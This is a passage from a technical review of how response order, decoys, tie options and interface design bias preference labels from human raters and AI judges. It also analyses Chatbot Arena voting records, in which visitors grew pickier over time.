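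The direction of the order effect also varies between datasets. In *Style Over Substance* (2023), crowdworkers clearly favoured the first answer, whereas preferences in HelpSteer2-Preference leaned towards the second. In HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues found an average preference close to zero in every part of the dataset. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022) notes that the last items people see have more influence when they judge immediately, as raters usually do.

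The order of the answer buttons can matter too. In a field test on an online labour market, *Designing Informative Rating Systems* (2018) shuffled the six answer choices to a rating question. The choice shown first got 25.2% of 26,978 answers, while each of the others got between 14% and 17%. Up to 13% of the raters may have selected the first choice without reading any of the choices. The question was about hired workers, but annotators could also favour the label button at the top of a list.

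### What position does to a reward score

A reward model has no information about where a response appeared, so it can't learn a position effect as such. Instead, the effect either weakens the scores or raises those of responses that tended to appear in the favoured position.

In the earlier example, with a true gap of 1 and a position effect of 0.5, the better response won 72% of comparisons when the order was random. The fitted gap is ln(72/28), or 0.94, so the position effect makes it only 6% smaller than the true gap. The table shows results for other position effects with the same true gap.

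| Position effect | Better response wins in favoured position | Better response wins in other position | Fitted gap, random order | Fitted gap, always in favoured position | Fitted gap, always in other position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 76% | 70% | 1.00 | 1.13 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 82% | 62% | 0.94 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 88% | 50% | 0.80 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 95% | 27% | 0.45 | 3 | −1 |

The first row roughly matches HelpSteer2-Preference. If position caused the whole imbalance and the responses in each pair were otherwise close in quality, the position effect would be ln(41.6/36.5), or 0.13. The effect would have to be somewhat larger if many pairs had a clearly better response, since position hardly changes the labels on those pairs.

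Random order shrinks the gap but never reverses it, however large the position effect is. A fixed order can reverse the gap, as the last row shows, or create one between equally good models. For example, if a new model's responses are no better than the old model's but always appear in the position that adds 0.5, they score 0.5 higher. If they also happen to be longer, the reward model may learn to favor length.

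Developers can estimate the position effect and remove it if they varied the order of the responses. They model the log odds that raters prefer response A as the quality gap between the responses, plus the position effect when A is in the favoured position, or minus it when A is in the other. Suppose A wins 82% of the time in the favoured position and 62% in the other, which correspond to log odds of about 1.5 and 0.5. Half their sum is the quality gap, 1, and half their difference is the position effect, 0.5. If A was always in the favoured position, the developers have only the 1.5, which could be any combination of quality and position. *DIAL* (2026), a method for correcting AI judges, likewise adds display order as a variable in the Bradley–Terry model, and notes that the design of the comparisons determines whether its effect can be separated from quality.

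### Scoring responses or comparing them

Developers can ask raters to score each response and infer the preference from the scores, or ask for the preference directly. The answers often differ. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) collected scores from 1 to 7 for responses from Alpaca-7B and separately asked people to compare the same responses. The two methods disagreed in 59% of 500 comparisons.

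That figure sounds worse than it is because most of the disagreements involve a tie. In 45% of all comparisons, one method gave a tie and the other gave a winner. The methods picked opposite winners in 14%, which is about a third of the cases in which both picked a winner. Some of the disagreement is also ordinary disagreement between people. Bansal and colleagues found that one person's comparisons matched the majority of three others only 62.7% of the time, with half credit when just one side called a tie.

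In Dsouza and Kovatchev's study, the same students used both methods, so differences between people can't explain differences between the methods' results. The students' side-by-side choices matched the choices implied by their own scores in 60% of cases. If a tie counts as compatible with either winner, the figure rises to 88%, and the remaining 12% or so are outright reversals. Two different students who compared the same pair side by side agreed 59% of the time, so changing the method altered the answers about as much as changing the student did.

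Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that comparisons and scores may measure different things. Their strongest evidence is that the pairs that caused serious disagreement under one method mostly didn't under the other. The overlap between the two sets was only 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the students never repeated the same method, and people change their answers even when the task stays the same, so some of the mismatch would probably have appeared anyway. Agreement between students was similar for both methods, so the study found no evidence that comparisons are more reliable than scores.

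The results from HelpSteer2-Preference suggest that seeing responses together matters more than how the question is phrased. Its raters scored two responses and then compared them in the same task. The correlation between the difference in scores and the stated preference was 0.90, against 0.55 for Dsouza and Kovatchev's students, who scored each response on its own. This fits Hsee's finding that preferences change between separate and joint evaluation. The two correlations aren't directly comparable, though, because the HelpSteer2 figures combine several raters and exclude outliers, which raises the correlation.

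Direct comparison picks up smaller differences than scoring does. When two responses in HelpSteer2-Preference had the same helpfulness score, the raters' combined judgement still favoured one of them 45.5% of the time. In early experiments, the same team also found that preferences inferred from scores were poor training data for Bradley–Terry models.

Whether people score responses or compare them can affect which reward model seems better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores and another on comparisons, with GPT-3.5-Turbo supplying the labels for both. They used each to pick the best of 64 responses, and people judged the results against those of a reference model. When people compared responses directly, the reward model trained on comparisons raised the win rate by 11.2 points and the one trained on scores raised it by 5.3. When people scored responses separately,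 the gains were 4.3 and 5 points, respectively. A developer who uses the same feedback method for training and testing could therefore overestimate the benefit.

### Ties, time and the number of responses

The answer options affect how raters deal with two bad responses. PARIKSHA's workers also checked individual responses for hallucinations (made-up information). When both responses in a pair contained hallucinations, people picked a winner 53% of the time, while the AI judge, GPT-4, did so 87% of the time. After inspecting some of the ties, Watts and colleagues concluded that people had a higher standard for a good response and were better at spotting hallucinations than GPT-4.

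Part of the difference arises because the researchers counted a three-way split among people as a tie, whereas GPT-4 cast only one vote. Picking a winner isn't always a mistake, as one response may contain a much smaller error. But without a tie button, raters would also have had to pick a winner in the 47% of these pairs that had none, unless they could reject both responses. A reward model trained on those labels would learn to score one hallucinated response above another for reasons that raters had considered too weak to justify a preference.

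HelpSteer2 removed the tie option to stop raters from avoiding a choice and make them look for small differences. Its 45.5% result suggests that this sometimes works. In the remaining pairs with equal scores, the forced choices mostly cancelled out or were too inconsistent to show a preference. Forcing a choice is therefore safer with several raters per pair than with one.

Instructions and training probably matter as well. In HelpSteer3-Preference, raters from one company gave stronger judgments than raters from the company that handled languages other than English, who more often chose "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suspect that the first company had trained its raters, perhaps unintentionally, to be decisive. The two groups also judged different material, which could explain some of the difference.

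The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls interface design "more of an art than a science" because few people have studied how subtle changes to an interface affect raters. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that interface design and other interventions can bring people's choices closer to the pattern a particular preference model assumes. Its experiments used sequences of actions instead of chatbot responses. It concludes that labels reflect the interface as well as the rater, and that a developer can use this to collect labels that suit the training method.

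Raters spend most of their time reading. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), raters needed 419 seconds to choose between two long responses to a difficult prompt, and 455 seconds, only 9% more, when they also marked the passages they liked or disliked. So once a rater has read both responses, a further question, such as whether the better one is acceptable, should add little time. A third or fourth response should add much more, because the rater has to read it.

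It is less clear whether larger sets make raters less reliable. Koo and colleagues had six crowdworkers rank 13 responses at a time. Their rankings had an average overlap of 0.54, on a scale where 1 means identical and the top places count most. Rankings reconstructed from other workers' pairwise choices had overlaps of 0.39 to 0.50. The difference may not be due to list length, because each worker who judged pairs saw only some of the models, and saw some more often than others. A proper test would give the same people the same responses in sets of different sizes.

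### Whether raters would choose the same response again

The firmness of a rater's preference limits how much the choice set can change the label. Three studies from 2026 test how firm raters' preferences are.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose between two chatbot responses and then explain each choice on a new page. Four times per person, the new page showed the response they had rejected, under a heading that identified it as the one they had selected. Participants failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 reported none. One participant had chosen an answer that linked Lucifer to the planet Venus. After the swap, they praised the other answer as "specific and accurate", although it described Lucifer as a planet.

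Because the responses were swapped after participants chose, the experiment doesn't show that they chose at random. They may have forgotten which of two similar texts they picked, or trusted the page over their memory. Sometimes they defended the swapped response using points from the one they had chosen, which suggests they remembered something. The experiment does show that a fluent explanation is weak evidence of a firm preference, yet developers often collect explanations to improve quality, as HelpSteer2-Preference and PARIKSHA did.

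Asking the same people again later is a more direct test. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two answers to questions from their own chat histories, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Three days later, ten participants judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier answers. They favoured the same response in 51 of 75 cases (68%). The rate was 73.9% when they had first rated a response "much better" and 58.6% when they had rated it "slightly better". With so few participants, the difference could be chance, though it is in the expected direction. The researchers used only the "much better" labels to train and test their model.

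Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that some labels don't record a preference. They borrow the term "non-attitude" from survey research, where people often answer questions they have no opinion about. They distinguish non-attitudes from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever seems relevant, and from measurement artifacts, such as a label from a rater who misread the task.

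To look for these, they searched the public dataset PRISM for people who had scored an identical exchange more than once. They found 44 cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100, and classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine preference that hadn't settled. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

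The researchers selected these cases for being inconsistent, so the proportions don't imply that most labels are non-attitudes. The classification also depends on judging whether the content gives people any reason to have a preference. The researchers matched only the prompt, the response and the model, so if the greeting appeared next to different responses each time, those responses could explain some of the change.

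In a second dataset, people scored how harmful prompts were. Removing the less consistent raters changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts and raised the average harm score by about 13 points. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency is biased towards leniency and won't average out. But someone who scores almost everything near 100 will also look very consistent, which is a simpler explanation for at least part of the result. The researchers also acknowledge that many comparisons involve clear differences in quality, on which people probably do have stable preferences.

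### How far a choice set can move a label

The repeat-labelling rates give a rough idea of how much room there is for the choice set to change labels. Suppose a rater has a fixed chance of preferring one response and makes a fresh decision each time. A repeat rate of 68% then implies a chance of 80%, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The same calculation gives about 71% for "slightly better" and 85% for "much better". These estimates are probably a little low, since participants could also switch to "about the same". The table shows the range of choice rates when a feature of the choice set raises or lowers the log odds.

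| Rater's preference | Shift of 0.13 | Shift of 0.5 | Shift of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47–53% | 38–62% | 27–73% |
| Slightly better | 68–73% | 59–80% | 47–87% |
| Much better | 83–86% | 77–90% | 67–94% |

The possible position effect in HelpSteer2-Preference is a shift of 0.13 in log-odds. The average decoy in the experiments by Huber and colleagues would produce a shift of about 0.4 if it turned an even split into 59% against 39%. Nobody has shown that decoys work as well on chatbot responses, but if they did, they would rarely overturn a strong preference and could easily decide a close one.

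Randomizing the order of responses does not remove the effect of a decoy, because the decoy helps the same response in any order. It also does not correct for raters who have no preference and choose the longer or more neatly formatted response. Those choices all push the reward model in the same direction.

Reward models depend heavily on the labels of close pairs. Wu trained reward models on Anthropic's preference data after reversing some of the labels. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the largest score gaps did little harm, but when the 30% with the smallest gaps were reversed, the models learned almost nothing. A realistic choice set would do far less damage, since a shift of 0.5 changes only about 12 in 100 labels on an evenly matched pair. When Wu reversed labels at random, the average score gap between chosen and rejected responses halved at 16% reversed for a small model and 33% for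 a larger one.

Developers could easily miss such damage. With 10% of labels reversed at random, the reward models' accuracy on pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points. With 50% reversed, the labels contained no information about quality, and best-of-N sampling worked no better than picking a response at random, but the reward model's scores for the selected responses still rose as N increased.

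## Annotation experiments with AI judges

AI judges supply many preference labels, so anything that shifts their picks can shift the learned reward. They are easier to test than people because an experimenter can show them the same responses in every order without earlier showings affecting later picks. The tests are also cheap. One experiment described below made almost 300,000 model calls for $6.79.

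### Swapping two responses

*Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) tested 15 AI judges on answers to general questions and programming tasks, with over 150,000 evaluations. When the researchers repeated some prompts exactly, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their most common verdict at least 95% of the time. When the researchers swapped the order of the two answers, each of these judges picked the same answer as before only 82% of the time on the general questions, so most of the reversals must come from the order, not chance. Claude 3 Haiku, a weaker judge, picked the same answer after the swap 57% of the time on the general questions and 23% on the programming tasks.

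Judges were more consistent when one model's answers were much better than the other's, but this is partly a result of how the quality gap was measured. Shi and colleagues calculated the gap from the judges' own verdicts and counted each reversal as a tie, so if every verdict reversed, the gap would be zero, however different the answers were. *FiRE* (2026), which covers machine translation, used agreement among people to separate easy cases from hard ones. It concludes that difficulty and order sensitivity are partly separate problems.

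Newer judges still sometimes change their verdict when the order of the two responses is swapped. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) tested 12 judges on 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages, and on average 65% of verdicts stayed the same after a swap. The figure was 87% for Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 83% for GPT-5 and 31% for the small Qwen2.5-7B. *LLMAdBench* (2026) had eight judges compare responses that contained advertising. On average, 31% of their verdicts were inconsistent after a swap, and the best judge's rate was 24%.

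*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found an even higher rate with four open-weight models, which named different winners in 55% of swapped pairs. Gemma 2 did so in 79%. Simple indecision can't explain a rate above 50%, because a judge that picks its preferred response with probability p each time reverses with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 50%. A judge that picked the first response 88% of the time regardless of content would reverse at Gemma 2's rate, since 0.88² + 0.12² = 0.79.

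Comparisons with people are harder to interpret. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) took 27,734 response pairs from three human preference datasets, randomized the order within each pair, and gave them to three judges. GPT-5.1 picked the second response 53.1% of the time, Gemini 3 Flash 52.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 61.2%. The response that people had preferred was second almost exactly half the time. Because people made their choices before the shuffling, it would produce a figure near 50% however biased they were, so this result doesn't show that people are free of position effects.

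GPT-5.1's lean is 0.12 in log odds, about as large as the possible position effect of 0.13 among the human raters of HelpSteer2-Preference. Claude Sonnet 4.5's lean is 0.46.

The same judge can favour different positions on different material. The table adds results from *BayesJudge* (2026), which used article summaries, and *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), which used short factual answers.

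| Judge | Material | Favoured position |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Responses in seven languages (Mikhailov and colleagues) | First |
| GPT-4o-mini | Summaries (*BayesJudge*) | Second |
| GPT-4o-mini | Factual answers (Xu, Zeng and colleagues) | Second |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Summaries (*BayesJudge*) | Second, strongly |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Factual answers (Xu, Zeng and colleagues) | Almost none |
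| GPT-5.1 | Chatbot responses (Wedgwood and colleagues) | Second, slightly |
| GPT-5.1 | Factual answers (Xu, Zeng and colleagues) | First |

The prompts and the material both differed, so the table doesn't show which of them matters. Either way, a developer can't measure a judge's position effect once and subtract it from every dataset.

### Longer lists

Shi and colleagues also asked four judges to pick the best of three answers. They rotated the list so that each answer appeared once in each position, and counted a judge as consistent only if it picked the same answer all three times.

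This test is stricter than a single swap, so some drop in consistency is inevitable. The last column of the table shows an estimate of the expected drop if a judge picks its preferred answer with a fixed probability, calculated from the results for pairs.

| Judge | Consistent on pairs | Consistent on lists of three | Expected on lists of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82% | 67% | 73% |
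| GPT-4o | 76% | 68% | 64% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62% | 55% | 42% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 70% | 34% | 54% |

Only GPT-3.5 Turbo did much worse than expected. The comparison is rough because the answers in the lists came from different models than those in the pairs, but it gives little reason to think that adding a third answer makes capable judges much more sensitive to order.

Answer order is harder to balance in longer lists. For Nectar, an older dataset, GPT-4 ranked seven answers to each prompt, which gives 21 pairs per ranking. Seven answers can appear in 5,040 orders, which is too many to test. Rotation needs only seven orders, but each answer follows the same neighbour in six of them. If a judge's opinion of an answer depends on the one before it, rotation won't remove that effect.

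The letters or names attached to responses can also affect which one a judge picks. Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, asked models to choose among four equally acceptable options with arbitrary names. Grok 3 picked the first option all 50 times. One version of Cohere Command picked the option named "RV" in 47 of 48 usable answers, wherever it appeared. Across 711 tests with enough usable answers, models favored the first option in 266 and avoided it in 211. If a developer swaps two responses but always labels the first one "A", a preference for the letter will look like a preference for the position.

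Models also avoid the first option when choosing between products. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) gave six models sets of three products to choose from, and listing a product first lowered its chance of being chosen by 16 to 37 percentage points. However, these were shopping decisions, not judgements of written responses.

### What averaging both orders repairs

The usual remedy is to show each pair in both orders. If the verdicts disagree, the developer can count the pair as a tie or discard it.

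These two options affect the learned scores differently. In the earlier example, with a 1-point lead and a position effect of 2, the better response wins 95% of the time in the favoured position and 27% in the other. Counting reversals as ties shrinks the learned gap to 0.45, as random order does.

If the developer discards the reversals, the remaining pairs are those where the judge picks the better response in both orders (25.6% of all pairs) or the worse one in both orders (3.5%). The learned gap is then ln(25.6/3.5), or about 2. In general, this method doubles the true gap whatever the size of the position effect, because the effect is added in one order and subtracted in the other. Doubling every gap leaves the ranking unchanged, but in this example the developer loses 71% of the pairs.

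That calculation assumes that the judge makes a fresh, partly random decision each time, but the best judges Shi and colleagues tested were nearly deterministic. If the quality gap between two responses is smaller than the position effect, such a judge will change its verdict almost every time the order is swapped, and repeating the comparison won't reveal which response is better. These close pairs then drop out of the data, and Wu's experiments suggest that reward models depend heavily on them.

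Awuni and colleagues give an example of a real preference that averaging hides. Their judges favoured responses from their own model family by 6.7 percentage points when verdicts that reversed with the order of the responses counted as ties, and by 21.1 points among pairs with the same verdict in both orders. The 21.1-point figure isn't a corrected estimate, since some judges contributed far more consistent pairs than others. Averaging would shrink a judge's measured preference for accurate responses in the same way.

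Removing a position effect doesn't always make labels more accurate. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) had judges choose a score from a list and varied the order of the scores. Balancing the order improved agreement with people in 8 of 12 tests, all with strongly biased judges. The other four were inconclusive.

Averaging over both orders also doesn't remove a judge's preference for features of the response itself. Xu, Zeng and colleagues made sets of 30 factual answers, five of them fully correct, and added elaborate but empty phrasing regardless of their quality. With five judges that favoured this phrasing, ranking answers by number of wins identified 61% of the correct ones. A majority vote over both orders still identified 61%, while correcting for elaborate phrasing identified 85%.

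The correction worked because the researchers had made elaboration unrelated to quality. On real summaries, where people rated longer ones higher, correcting for length reduced the share of top summaries found from 52% to 43%. As with the habits in Xing's model, a developer can't tell from comparisons alone whether style is related to quality, because swapping the order of responses never changes their style. To measure the preference for elaboration, the researchers had judges compare plain and elaborate versions of the same content.

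Adding more judges also does not remove tendencies that they share. When one of the five best judges in Mikhailov and colleagues' tests disagreed with the human label, another also disagreed 69% of the time, and their majority vote was no more accurate than the best single judge. On 9% of comparisons, all five agreed on a verdict that contradicted the human label. In most of these cases, the person had chosen a tie and the judges had picked a winner.

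### Adding one option to the list

The most direct test of the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) in an AI system is *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, October 2026). It studied Jev, a commercial model that reads a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data.

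In this test, Jev classified texts rather than judging chatbot responses. One dataset covered 77 kinds of request from bank customers, another covered 150 kinds of request to an assistant, and a third covered four news topics. For each text, the researchers offered Jev the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, with or without a third option. They averaged the results over different orders of the options to cancel position effects.

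Even if IIA held, the log odds between the first two would change a little, because Jev gives slightly different probabilities when it receives the same input twice. Rajput and colleagues therefore ran every set of options twice and calculated

y = (shift)² − (n₃² + n₂²)/2

where n₃ and n₂ are the differences between repeats with three options and with two. If IIA holds, y averages zero. Otherwise, the square root of its average is the typical size of the real shift, regardless of direction.

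The table shows results for the two datasets of requests. The shifts come from texts where both original options had at least a 5% chance. The last column covers all 1,000 banking texts. On those texts, Jev's top choice changed 1% of the time between identical calls.

| Added option | Typical shift in log odds | Average shift towards right answer | Top choice changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated topic | 0.20–0.23 | 0.05 | 6% |
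| Random label from the same dataset | 0.20–0.21 | 0.03 | 6% |
| Similar to the right answer | 0.26–0.31 | 0.01 | 5% |
| Similar to the wrong answer | 0.24–0.32 | 0.10 | 5% |
| Paraphrase of the wrong answer | 0.43–0.52 | 0.36 | 15% |

Every kind of added option violated independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), including unrelated topics that received at most 0.1% of the probability. A shift of 0.3 in log-odds would change a 70% chance to roughly 63% or 76%, depending on the direction.

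An option similar to the wrong answer helped the right one, as the similarity effect predicts. An attraction effect would have helped the wrong answer. The similarity effect also predicts that an option similar to the right answer will hurt it, but Rajput and colleagues detected no such harm. Unrelated options moved the odds slightly towards the right answer, so a general drift in that direction may have hidden the harm.

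The paraphrase repeats the meaning of another option, as "feline" does beside "cat", so Jev's choices can show whether it behaves more like the multinomial logit model or Tversky's elimination by aspects.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Paraphrase of wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the paraphrase | 65.6% | 34.4% | – |
| Logit prediction | 48.8% | 25.6% | 25.6% |
| Elimination by aspects | 65.6% | 17.2% | 17.2% |
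| Jev's result | 64.0% | 23.6% | 12.4% |

The right answer kept nearly all its probability, as elimination by aspects predicts, but the paraphrase got only about a third of the combined wrong share rather than half. If a developer fitted scores to these shares, vote-splitting would this time favour the right answer, increasing its lead over the original wrong answer from 0.65 to 1.00.

The shifts grew steadily with the number of options. With unrelated labels as padding, the typical shift was 0.26 for four options, 0.39 for eight and 1.02 for 255. Accuracy hardly changed up to 16 options but fell from 85.3% to 81.4% at 255. Padding with labels from the same dataset had a smaller effect. The amount of text didn't cause the shifts, because adding up to 128 unrelated yes/no questions to the same call left the probabilities almost unchanged.

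### Scoring options one at a time

Rajput and colleagues also tested a remedy. They asked Jev a separate yes/no question about each option and chose the option with the highest probability of "yes". Adding options then moved the log odds by less than 0.02, but Jev picked the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often than with a list. For 128 options, accuracy was 69% with yes/no questions and 85% with a list.

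One possible reason is that a list shows how the options differ. "Card not working" may seem a good description of a customer's problem until "card expired" appears beside it. Human raters face the same trade-off because some qualities are hard to judge without a comparison, as Hsee's experiments found.

Independent scoring isn't always less accurate, though. Rajput and colleagues also tested Kev-4B, a different model that scores each option separately. On the harder texts with only two options, Kev-4B was right 75% of the time and Jev was right 73% of the time. With 255 options, including unrelated ones, Kev-4B fell to 58% and Jev to 63%. For the short lists that raters usually see, any loss of accuracy from independent scoring may therefore depend more on the model than on the method.

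Rajput and colleagues recommend using Jev with lists to pick an answer and with yes/no questions to get scores that are comparable across lists.

### Decoys

Older experiments used true decoys, unlike the Jev study, where none of the added labels was one. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) gave language models choices between products with different prices and quality ratings, modelled on the choices used by Huber and colleagues. A decoy favouring the more expensive product raised that product's share of GPT-4's choices by 38 percentage points. A decoy favouring the cheaper product raised its share by 5 points, which was not statistically significant.

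Some older models seemed to show the opposite effect. Adding a decoy lowered the cheaper product's share by 17 points for the original GPT-3, but this model almost always picked the last option. With balanced orders, a model that always did so would produce the same 17-point fall, because each product is last half the time with two options and a third of the time with three. The odds between the two main products wouldn't change. Averaging over orders therefore can't remove the effect of position when the measure is an option's share.

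Flan-T5-XXL, an open model from Google, almost always chose the more expensive product when there was no decoy, so adding one could hardly raise that share. Instead, the share fell by 18 points because the model sometimes switched to a decoy that cost even more.

*Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as recruiters for six jobs. In one example, the first nurse had three years' experience in one skill and six in another, equally important skill, while the second had six and three. The decoy had two and five years, so it was worse than the first nurse, the target, in both skills but worse than the second in only one. Averaged over all six orders of the three candidates, decoys raised the target's share of choices for every job with GPT-3.5 and for five of the six with GPT-4.

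The exception was a mechanical engineering job, where giving the decoy the same degree as the target did produce an effect. Candidates who were worse than both rivals had little influence. With GPT-3.5, the decoy worked only when it had the same gender as the target, which suggests that ease of comparison matters for models, as it seems to for people. The researchers also added a warning that explained the attraction effect, gave an example and advised how to avoid it. The warning did not significantly change the effect on average, and for some jobs the effect grew slightly.

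Several differences probably explain why these studies and the Jev study appear to disagree. The job candidates and products were described with numbers that made the decoy obviously inferior. Jev's options were short labels, and a label that resembles a wrong answer isn't clearly worse than that answer, so the two can split the same probability. Jev's task also had a right answer, while the hiring task was designed to make the two main candidates equally good. Rajput and colleagues leave true decoys and preference tasks to future work, so their result doesn't contradict the hiring experiments.

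GPT-4 may also have learned about the attraction effect from descriptions of the original experiments, which used similar numbers. To avoid this problem, *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tests for attraction and compromise effects with new product descriptions that the models couldn't have seen in training.

The decoy experiments show that an AI model can be influenced by an option it rarely picks, even when the experimenter balances the order. They don't show how often this happens with chatbot responses. A direct test would add a damaged copy of one response to a pair, show the judge all three in every order, and check whether the odds of it choosing one original over the other change.

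## Voting records from public comparison sites

Visitors to Chatbot Arena cast about 1.8 million votes between April 2023 and August 2024, far more labels than the human annotation experiments collected. According to Arena's *How It Works*, the site shares some visitor feedback with model developers, so votes can affect training as well as public rankings. However, the site was not designed as an experiment on choice sets, which limits what researchers can learn from its records.

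### What the votes can show

The site picks two models for each prompt and reveals their names only after the visitor votes "A", "B", "tie" or "both are bad". The public log for this period records the two models, the vote, the time, the language of the prompt, the length of each answer and a code based on the visitor's network address, but no text. Chen and colleagues found that 18.7% of the logged votes were ties and 17.0% were "both are bad".

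Visitors can't pick the models or see their names, so a lopsided vote between two models is good evidence that visitors preferred one model's answers. The votes are much weaker evidence of how the buttons affect voting, because every visitor gets the same four buttons. When someone presses "both are bad", the log doesn't show which answer they would have picked without that button. Comparing votes from before and after the button was introduced would hardly help, since the log starts only five days before the change. In Dhar and Simonson's experiments, letting shoppers decline to choose changed which product won. To test for a similar effect, the site would have to hide the button from a random group of visitors.

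Visitors also decide for themselves what counts as bad. The site, then called LMArena, told them they might find that both responses "aren't up to your standards".

Visitors also choose what to ask and whether to vote, so the votes aren't a random sample. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) points out that Bradley–Terry rankings assume unbiased sampling of pairs, but Arena changes how often it shows each model. Zhao, Rush and Goyal, in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, warn that the rankings can become unreliable even if only 10% of votes are careless or malicious. A vote can also influence later answers. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* describes a newer interface that draws two new models after each vote and gives both the winning answer as context.

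### Harsher verdicts on unchanged models

Chen and colleagues used the log to test whether people's standards had changed. They kept only models with fixed versions, such as dated releases and models with published weights. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of models, cast from May 2023 to August 2024. They then compared votes on the same pair at different times.

Within a given pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month; the average share was 17.1%. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in both May–October 2023 and February–August 2024. The share rose in all 14 pairs, and their overall share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

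Preferences between the models were much more stable. When visitors picked a winner, they chose the stronger model about two-thirds of the time. In 2024, that share had no trend (0.00 points a month), while the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 points a month. The additional "both are bad" votes replaced votes for a winner, and the share of ties stayed level. Preferences were less stable in 2023, when the stronger model's share fell by up to 9 points during the first few months, but the site had few votes then.

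In Chen and colleagues' threshold model, with r as the acceptability threshold and q(A) and q(B) as the perceived qualities of the two answers, a visitor rejects both when

max(q(A), q(B)) < r

For a fixed pair of models, visitors can reject answers more often because their threshold for accepting one rises, because they look more closely and notice more flaws, or because the answers get worse, for example on harder prompts. Chen and colleagues count both a higher threshold and closer scrutiny as pickiness, since they can't tell the two apart from the votes.

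Raising the threshold removes comparisons in which both answers are poor. This could change the ranking, because the stronger model might win those comparisons more or less often than others. The ranking stays the same if the random parts of perceived quality follow the extreme value distribution that underlies the Bradley–Terry formula. In that case, the quality of the better answer gives no information about which model wrote it, so a higher threshold removes the same fraction of each model's wins.

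The table shows how Chen and colleagues tested other explanations for the rise in rejections.

| Possible explanation | Test | Rise in "both are bad" (points a month) |
|---|---|---|
| Harder prompts | Adjust for language, content, difficulty and conversation | 1.57 |
| Harder prompts | Use only easy, single-turn English prompts | 1.30 |
| Changes in how companies ran the models | Use only models whose answer length was stable | 1.16 |
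| Changes to the website | Compare votes only between interface changes | 1.03–2.61 |
| Different visitors | Compare each visitor's votes over time | 1.90 |
| Different visitors | Compare the same visitor's votes on the same pair | 2.30 |

Newcomers also became harsher. Each month's new visitors were 1.25 percentage points more likely than the previous month's to reject both answers in their first recorded vote on a given pair. They therefore seem to have arrived with higher standards, rather than learning them only on the site.

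Seeing one strong model didn't make visitors measurably harsher in their next verdict. When the better model in a visitor's previous battle was rated 100 points higher, the visitor was 0.11 percentage points less likely to reject the next two answers, which is indistinguishable from no effect. This test is closer to a randomised experiment than the others because the site chose the models in the previous battle. The result fits the idea that visitors' standards rise slowly with experience.

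Chen and colleagues admit that they can't show what raised the standard. The log doesn't record which other AI systems visitors used. The average rating of the models on the site also rose almost in a straight line, so anything else that grew steadily over the same months would fit the data equally well. A network address may not identify one person, and the site's visitors are not typical of the public. Without the text of the prompts, Chen and colleagues couldn't compare verdicts on identical questions, so they may not have fully accounted for prompts becoming harder.

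The timing of the votes is another weakness. Visitors cast 92% of them in 2024, and the typical vote came from a pair in use for only about two months. The 15-month trend therefore combines many shorter trends. Rejections also jumped in the last week of the log, when traffic surged, but the rise is still 1.56 points a month without that week.

### Better candidates and a moving threshold

Models on the site improved greatly over the period. A typical model from August 2024 would score about 78% against one from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. Visitors rejected both answers about as often at the end (20.6%) as at the start (19.4%). For a fixed pair of models, however, the rejection rate rose by 17.8 points, so visitors became pickier and better models must have offset nearly all of the effect.

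Better answers across the field most likely raised the acceptability threshold without much changing which of two answers people preferred. If so, improving a candidate pool may reduce rejections only temporarily, because raters get used to better responses. The previous-battle test suggests that one strong response isn't enough to raise the threshold.

Developers can combine votes for the better response from different periods more safely than judgements of whether a response is acceptable. If a reward model's zero marks the threshold of acceptability, as Rho and Lee propose, that threshold would differ between labels from 2023 and labels from 2024.

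Chen and colleagues tested a correction for this, which they call re-anchoring. For each of 18 models that visitors had judged often, they estimated how rejections changed from month to month using only pairs that didn't include that model, then subtracted those changes from the model's own results. This reduced the average rise in rejections from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Before the correction, 17 of the 18 models seemed to be getting significantly worse, but afterwards only three did.

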